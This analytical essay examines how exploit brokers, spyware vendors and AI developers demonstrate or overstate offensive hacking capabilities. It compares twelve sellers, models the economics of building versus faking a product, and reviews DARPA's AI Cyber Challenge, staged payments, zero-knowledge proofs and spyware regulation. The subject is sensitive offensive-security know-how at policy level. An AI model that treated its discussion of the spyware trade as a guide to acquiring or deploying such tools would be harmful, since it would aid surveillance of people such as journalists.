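| Seller | What it showed | To whom | Who controlled the test | What it sold | Did the claim hold up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VUPEN | Break-ins through Chrome | The public, then contest judges | VUPEN in 2011, the organizers in 2012 | Exploits | Yes, though the 2012 flaw was in Flash |
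| Zerodium | Price lists and a $1 million payout | Researchers and governments | Nobody | Exploits bought from others | Unconfirmed |
| Hacking Team | Spyware infecting devices | Police and intelligence agencies | Hacking Team | Spyware | Partly |
| NSO Group | Infection of a visitor's phone | Prospective customers | NSO, on a phone the visitor chose | Spyware | Yes, but the success rate is unknown |
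| Intellexa | A surveillance van | A reporter | Intellexa | Spyware and interception equipment | Not for "any smartphone" |
| HBGary Federal | A claim to have unmasked Anonymous | The press and agencies | Nobody | Social media analysis | Doubtful |
| Ability | Slides about ULIN | Investors | Nobody | Interception systems | Ownership claim false, performance unconfirmed |
| Anthropic | Flaws found by Mythos Preview | The public and partners | Anthropic, its partners and AISI | Access to a model | Largely, but it rated many flaws too severe |
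| OpenAI | Takeover of a test network | The public | AISI | Access to models | Yes, without active defenders |
| XBOW | First place on HackerOne | The public | The companies that judged its reports | Security testing | Yes, but not for "every submission" |
| Twenty | Its founders' careers | The US military | Unknown | AI hacking tools | Unknown |
| Booz Allen | A ranking of other firms' models | The public and officials | Booz Allen | Defenses against AI attackers | Ranking partly supported, product claim unconfirmed |

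In five of the twelve cases (VUPEN, NSO, Anthropic, OpenAI and XBOW), someone other than the seller controlled at least part of the test, and the main claim held up each time. The other seven have a much weaker record. Outside testing may not fully explain the difference, because capable sellers have more reason to accept it. Either way, a buyer should be warier of a seller that avoids outside testing, unless the seller has a good reason for secrecy, as Twenty may.

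Complete fakes seem to be rare among these cases. HBGary Federal may have had nothing that worked, and the man who sold Hacking Team a Microsoft Office exploit apparently had nothing that worked either. More often, the seller had a real product and claimed too much for it.

### Why models are easier to check than exploits

Showing an exploit can destroy its value, but a developer can demonstrate an AI model again and again and still have it to sell.

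The customers differ too. Spyware vendors sell to states, while AI developers sell all but their restricted models to almost everyone. A dissatisfied business can complain in public, as the lead maintainer of curl did about Mythos Preview. Government agencies rarely do, and they may not warn each other either. Some of the vendors DeSombre Bernsen interviewed said certain US agencies were so possessive that vendors avoided selling even unrelated products to other agencies.

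Resellers make it even harder for a seller to earn a reputation, good or bad. Roberts and colleagues identified ten resellers that handled spyware sales in Mexico. According to official documents, government buyers there acquired Pegasus under misleading contracts that hid both the product and its maker.

Criminals have in some ways solved this problem better. Allodi needed about six months to build an identity credible enough to enter the Russian forum he studied. Its administrators blocked a seller who wanted $3,000 for an exploit they considered effectively public. Anyone who cheats there risks losing an identity that took months to build, and all the other customers would see it happen.

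### The seller's choice in numbers

A simple calculation shows when a firm does better to build a product than to pretend it has one. Suppose a firm can win a $5 million contract by passing a demonstration that costs $0.3 million to stage. A real product passes 95% of the time. A firm that wins with a weak product has a 20% chance of losing $6 million later through refunds, lawsuits or lost business. The expected loss is $1.2 million, so winning by overstatement is worth $3.8 million on average.

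expected profit from overstating = chance that a weak product passes × $3.8 million − $0.3 million

expected profit from building = 95% × $5 million − $0.3 million − cost of building

The chance that a weak product passes depends on who runs the test. The figures below are the same as in the earlier example of a buyer updating its beliefs.

| Illustrative figures | Staged demonstration | Buyer's own test |
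|---|---|---|
| Chance that a weak product passes | 60% | 5% |
| Expected profit from overstating | $1.98 million | −$0.11 million |
| Expected profit from building, before the cost of building | $4.45 million | $4.45 million |
| Building is the best choice if it costs less than | $2.47 million | $4.45 million |

Overstating earns a vendor about $2.0 million when the buyer relies on a staged demonstration, so building the real capability is more profitable only if it costs less than about $2.5 million. If the buyer runs its own test instead, overstating loses money and building is profitable at any cost up to $4.45 million.

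Many real projects could fall between those two limits. Five engineers at $400,000 a year each would cost $3 million over eighteen months, the top of the range that DeSombre Bernsen's interviewees gave for a single exploit. The firm would make $1.45 million by building the product, which is better than doing nothing but less than the $1.98 million it could expect from faking the product in a staged demonstration.

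Punishment is a poor substitute for testing here. If weak products still passed 60% of the time, overstating would remain profitable until the chance of paying the $6 million rose from 20% to 75%, or the loss rose to $22.5 million. Customers who keep their purchases secret are unlikely to raise either that far. A test that weak products passed less than 8% of the time would make overstating unprofitable without any increase in the chance or size of the loss.

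Repeat business encourages good firms to build, but it doesn't drive out firms that overstate. Suppose the winner of the first contract can compete for a second worth $5 million, which real products win 90% of the time and weak ones 10%. With staged demonstrations, building is then worthwhile if it costs up to about $6.4 million, well above the limit with a strict test and no second contract. This may help explain why NSO, whose customers kept needing new exploits, employed so many researchers. But overstating still earns about $2.3 million.

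### Evidence that building pays

Google's count of zero-days used in real attacks is the best public evidence that sellers build or buy exploits that work. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, counted 90 in 2025, up from 78 in 2024 but below the record of 100 in 2023. For the first time, they linked more of these zero-days to commercial spyware vendors than to states' own espionage groups.

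Google could attribute only 42 of the 90 zero-days exploited in 2025. The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* reports that spyware vendors definitely or probably used 18 of those 42. Decipher's *Google* (2026) attributes 15 to state espionage groups, and criminals after money account for the other nine. Counting only firm attributions, spyware vendors lead state groups by 15 to 12, according to Computer Weekly's *Spyware suppliers exploit more zero-days than nation states*. The lead is three by either count, which is too small to support a strong conclusion. The 18 zero-days linked to spyware vendors are 43% of those attributed but only 20% of the total.

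These exploits had to work on targets that the seller had not prepared. Vendors also kept up as defenses improved. The number of zero-days in phone operating systems rose from 9 in 2024 to 15 in 2025, and Charrier and colleagues report that spyware vendors in particular found new ways around recent protections. Part of the increase comes from how zero-days are counted, because several of the exploit chains discovered in 2025 used three or more flaws, so one product could add several to the total.

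Google can count only what somebody detects, so its figures miss both the stealthiest products and any spyware that never worked. They are good evidence that some sellers profit from real ability, but almost no evidence about how many profit from overstating it.

The way US agencies buy exploits also rewards building rather than overstating. According to DeSombre Bernsen, a government buyer may test how often an exploit fails, since a failure can leave suspicious traces on the target's device. Small firms are the most exposed, and may be "one faulty bug away from going bankrupt".

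But American procurement also rewards things unrelated to the product. Sellers need security clearances, audited accounts and someone who knows the right official, all of which favor large contractors. Small firms and individual researchers often do the work as subcontractors, and the people who resell it may take much of the money.

Brokers' usual commissions don't easily explain how much they take. People in the industry told Roberts and colleagues that each broker in a chain adds 10% to 15%. At 15%, an exploit would have to change hands more than fourteen times for its price to rise from $100,000 to $750,000, the increase that a former official described to DeSombre Bernsen. A chain that long is implausible, so someone who knew the going price probably bought cheaply from a researcher who didn't. Spyware resellers can also add large mark-ups. One added nearly $1.5 million to the price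 of Pegasus when it sold the system to Poland's anti-corruption bureau. A high price for a working product therefore doesn't always mean high pay for the people who built it.

Investors also seem to expect spyware to be profitable. In their survey of the spyware market through 2024, Roberts and colleagues listed 561 companies, investors and individuals in 46 countries. The number of American investors rose from 11 to 31 in a year. Some of the growth in the list comes from better searching, since only 43 of the 130 new entries date from 2024. Investors can be wrong about what they are funding, as Ability's shareholders were.

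### Ability that other customers pay for

The AI developers fit the calculation less well, because they did not build their models mainly for security customers. Anthropic said Mythos Preview's hacking ability was a by-product of general improvements, and the company's finances make that plausible. At its third-quarter 2026 revenue, Anthropic takes in the full possible value of Twenty's contract with Cyber Command in less than two hours.

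If customers who want help with writing and programming have already paid for a model's development, offering its hacking ability to a security team costs little more. The security market then has much less influence on whether anyone builds the ability, though it still affects how sellers adapt and describe it. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-5.4-Cyber specifically for security work, and XBOW built checks and tools around AI models.

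Demand from defenders is also growing. Google's payments for reported flaws rose by more than 40% in 2025, according to Pesoli and colleagues. They argue that the price of a flaw or exploit depends on its usefulness, its scarcity, whether the buyer gets it exclusively, the legal risk and what alternatives exist, rather than on what it cost to produce. So if AI makes flaws cheap to find, a firm that only finds flaws will have trouble charging much for them. Exploit sellers would then have to compete more on reliability, stealth and exclusivity, which a single demonstration can hardly show.

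Sellers are already tempted to misrepresent whether an exploit is exclusive. Experts told Roberts and colleagues that demand is concentrated on a few targets, such as iPhones and Android phones. Some thought this gave brokers and resellers a reason to sell the same exploit to several vendors.

The market seems to reward building where buyers test products or keep coming back, which includes much of the trade in spyware and high-end exploits. It also rewards exaggerating a product that works. Suppose a firm can raise its chance of a $5 million sale from 50% to 60% by exaggerating slightly, and one in five sales made this way ends with a $1 million refund. On average, the exaggeration adds $500,000 in sales and $120,000 in refunds. Many sellers would find that tempting, and slight exaggeration of a working product is the most common kind of overstatement in the table.

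### Reasons to claim less

Some sellers have reason to understate what they can do, at least in public. The clearest example is NSO's denial that it could hack American phones. Regulation gives AI developers a similar incentive, as Anthropic's reply to the June 2026 export order showed.

Lawsuits are another risk. DeSombre Bernsen writes that vendors and officials worry about WhatsApp's case against NSO because the argument depended on explaining how NSO's exploits worked. US anti-hacking law has an exception for national security work that could protect most American firms, but as of 2025 no court had tested it. California's lawsuit against OpenAI may show how exposed AI developers are to a similar risk.

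These risks mostly affect whether a seller makes its claims in public or in private. If a public demonstration adds a 5% chance of a $20 million loss, the expected loss is $1 million. To justify that risk, the publicity would have to raise the chance of a $5 million sale by more than 20 percentage points. A firm that knows its few likely customers can avoid the risk by inviting them to a private demonstration. A company selling to thousands of businesses can't do that, so it has to advertise publicly, where regulators can also see its claims.

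Fear of regulation does not necessarily make bold claims more believable. If regulators investigate, a weak seller can escape controls by proving that its product is harmless, but a capable seller cannot. Boasting may therefore hurt the capable seller more, which is the opposite of what Spence's condition requires for a signal to be informative.

### A contest run by the buyer

The best public example of a test designed by a buyer is the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran with its health counterpart from 2023 to 2025. Teams built AI systems that find and fix flaws in open-source software. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organizers removed many ways for a weak system to look good. They used real programs and, in most of them, planted new flaws modeled on old ones, so that AI models could not have learned the answers in training.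 The seven finalists' systems ran for about 143 hours with no human help. Each team had the same budget of $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for AI models.

The organizers most wanted working fixes, so a fix earned up to six points and proof of a flaw up to two. Both earned less the later they were submitted. Teams also had to judge whether 13 reported flaws were real, and five were not. The organizers kept the penalty for inaccurate submissions mild to encourage experiments. A team lost 6% of its score on a task if half of its submissions were wrong. A customer that pays specialists to check every report would want a harsher penalty.

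According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the finalists did far better than the teams in the semifinal a year earlier.

| All teams combined | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of planted flaws found | 37% | 86% (54 of 63) |
| Share of planted flaws fixed | 25% | 68% (43 of 63) |
| Real, unplanted flaws found | 1 | 18 |

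The figures combine all the teams' results, so a customer that used only one of the systems should expect it to find fewer flaws. The organizers first announced that they had planted 70 flaws, which made the success rate 77%, but later corrected the number to 63.

A buyer that runs a fair test can still describe the results too favorably, as DARPA did with its figure of about $152 per task. Its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts any successful submission as a task, including a correct verdict on someone else's report. The teams spent $359,000 in total and found 72 different flaws, including the real ones, or about $5,000 per flaw. One customer would probably spend less than that, since seven teams were often looking for the same flaws, but $152 is certainly too low. Neither figure includes the cost of developing the systems.

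DARPA paid the top three teams $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million. It required every finalist to release its system for others to use, and no exploit broker could do that with its products and stay in business. But a buyer could adapt the idea of a contest. In DARPA's earlier Cyber Grand Challenge, which ended in 2016, teams attacked and defended programs made for the contest. An exploit for such a program is worthless elsewhere, so a seller loses nothing by showing it. A contest like this tests the team more than its product, which suits a buyer that will need new exploits every year. However, success against a specially written program may be a poor predictor of success against the latest iPhone.

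### Outside testers and staged payment

Independent evaluation suits AI models better than exploits because a tester can usually copy an exploit. DeSombre Bernsen warns that a testing company could steal an exploit if it competes with the seller. She proposes that the US government sponsor an exploit broker inside a federally funded research center, mainly to make buying simpler. Such a center could also test exploits, and it would have no rival products to sell. But it would work for the buyer, so sellers would still need to trust it not to keep the exploits it tested.

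Paying in stages lets buyers judge a product by how it performs after the sale. DARPA and other agencies set aside another $1.4 million for teams that could show they had used their systems in critical infrastructure, according to The Record's *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025*. Hacking Team's installments were simpler and depended only on the flaw remaining unfixed.

Suppose the buyer in the earlier calculation still relies on a staged demonstration but pays only $2 million at first. It pays the other $3 million after a year if the product has worked, as 90% of real products and 20% of weak ones do. The expected profit from overstating falls from $1.98 million to $0.54 million, while an honest seller's expected profit falls by only about $0.29 million. Building is now worthwhile at a cost of up to about $3.6 million.

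The drawback is that an honest seller has to wait for its money. A large contractor can afford to wait, but a small firm that lives on one or two sales a year may not survive until the last payment. A buyer could reduce the problem by paying small suppliers for some of their development work in advance, as Hacking Team did with Eugene Ching, but the buyer would then bear more of the risk of failure.

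### Proof without the method

A seller can prove some claims about an exploit without giving it away by using a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The buyer and seller first agree on a program and on what counts as a dangerous failure. The seller then runs the program on a secret input that causes the failure and produces a short proof that the run happened. *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026) explains that the buyer can check such a proof in milliseconds even if the computation took hours. The method works only if the proof system is sound, meaning that nobody can produce a valid proof of a false statement.

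*Cheesecloth* (Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues, 2023) showed that this can work for widely used software by generating proofs of well-known flaws in old versions of OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic, and the video program FFmpeg. Such a proof would be much stronger evidence than the hashes Anthropic published, because it shows that the flaw is real.

Blockchains suit the method particularly well. *Constraint-Level Design of zkEVMs* (2025), a survey, describes how a researcher could keep a series of transactions secret while proving that they would empty an account. The proof follows the same rules as the real blockchain, so a buyer can be confident that the attack would work there, as long as nobody has changed the account or its code since.

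Phone exploits are harder to prove this way. A proof can show that a particular input makes a particular program fail, but not that an exploit will succeed nine times out of ten on phones with different settings and apps, that the attack would go unnoticed, or that nobody else has the exploit. The agreed statement also tells the buyer which program has a flaw and roughly what the flaw does, which may be enough to find it, as Miller warned. So these proofs can help a seller show that it has found a real flaw, but the buyer would still have to test how reliably the exploit works.

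### The Pall Mall Process

Britain and France began the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to agree on principles for making, selling, buying and using commercial hacking tools. It has since produced a code of practice for states, which mentions resellers, distributors and brokers but, according to Roberts and colleagues, has little detail on what they do. DeSombre Bernsen found that the participants seemed to disagree about what to tackle first. Early proposals covered how to handle zero-days and guidelines for vendors, while later discussion focused more on how international law applies to governments that use these tools.

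Roberts and colleagues want brokers and resellers that bid for government contracts to disclose their suppliers, owners and investors. They also suggest a voluntary certificate for firms with a record of accurate disclosure, human rights assessments and cooperation with official investigations. Certified firms would get faster licenses for low-risk sales and a better chance of winning government contracts.

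These conditions could reduce some kinds of overstatement, because a buyer that knows who made an exploit can ask about the maker's earlier work and may more easily discover that someone else has bought the same thing. But none of them tests whether a product works, and even honest disclosure doesn't tell the buyer how often the seller's exploits fail.

Reducing overstatement could also make abuse worse. In the calculation above, stricter tests raise the maximum cost at which a product is worth building from about $2.5 million to $4.45 million, so more working spyware would reach the market. For a journalist whom a government wants to watch, a vendor that exaggerates may be less dangerous than one whose product works every time. Governments that take part in the process are often customers too, and they could require both a reliability test and a check on the seller's other customers in the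 same contract.
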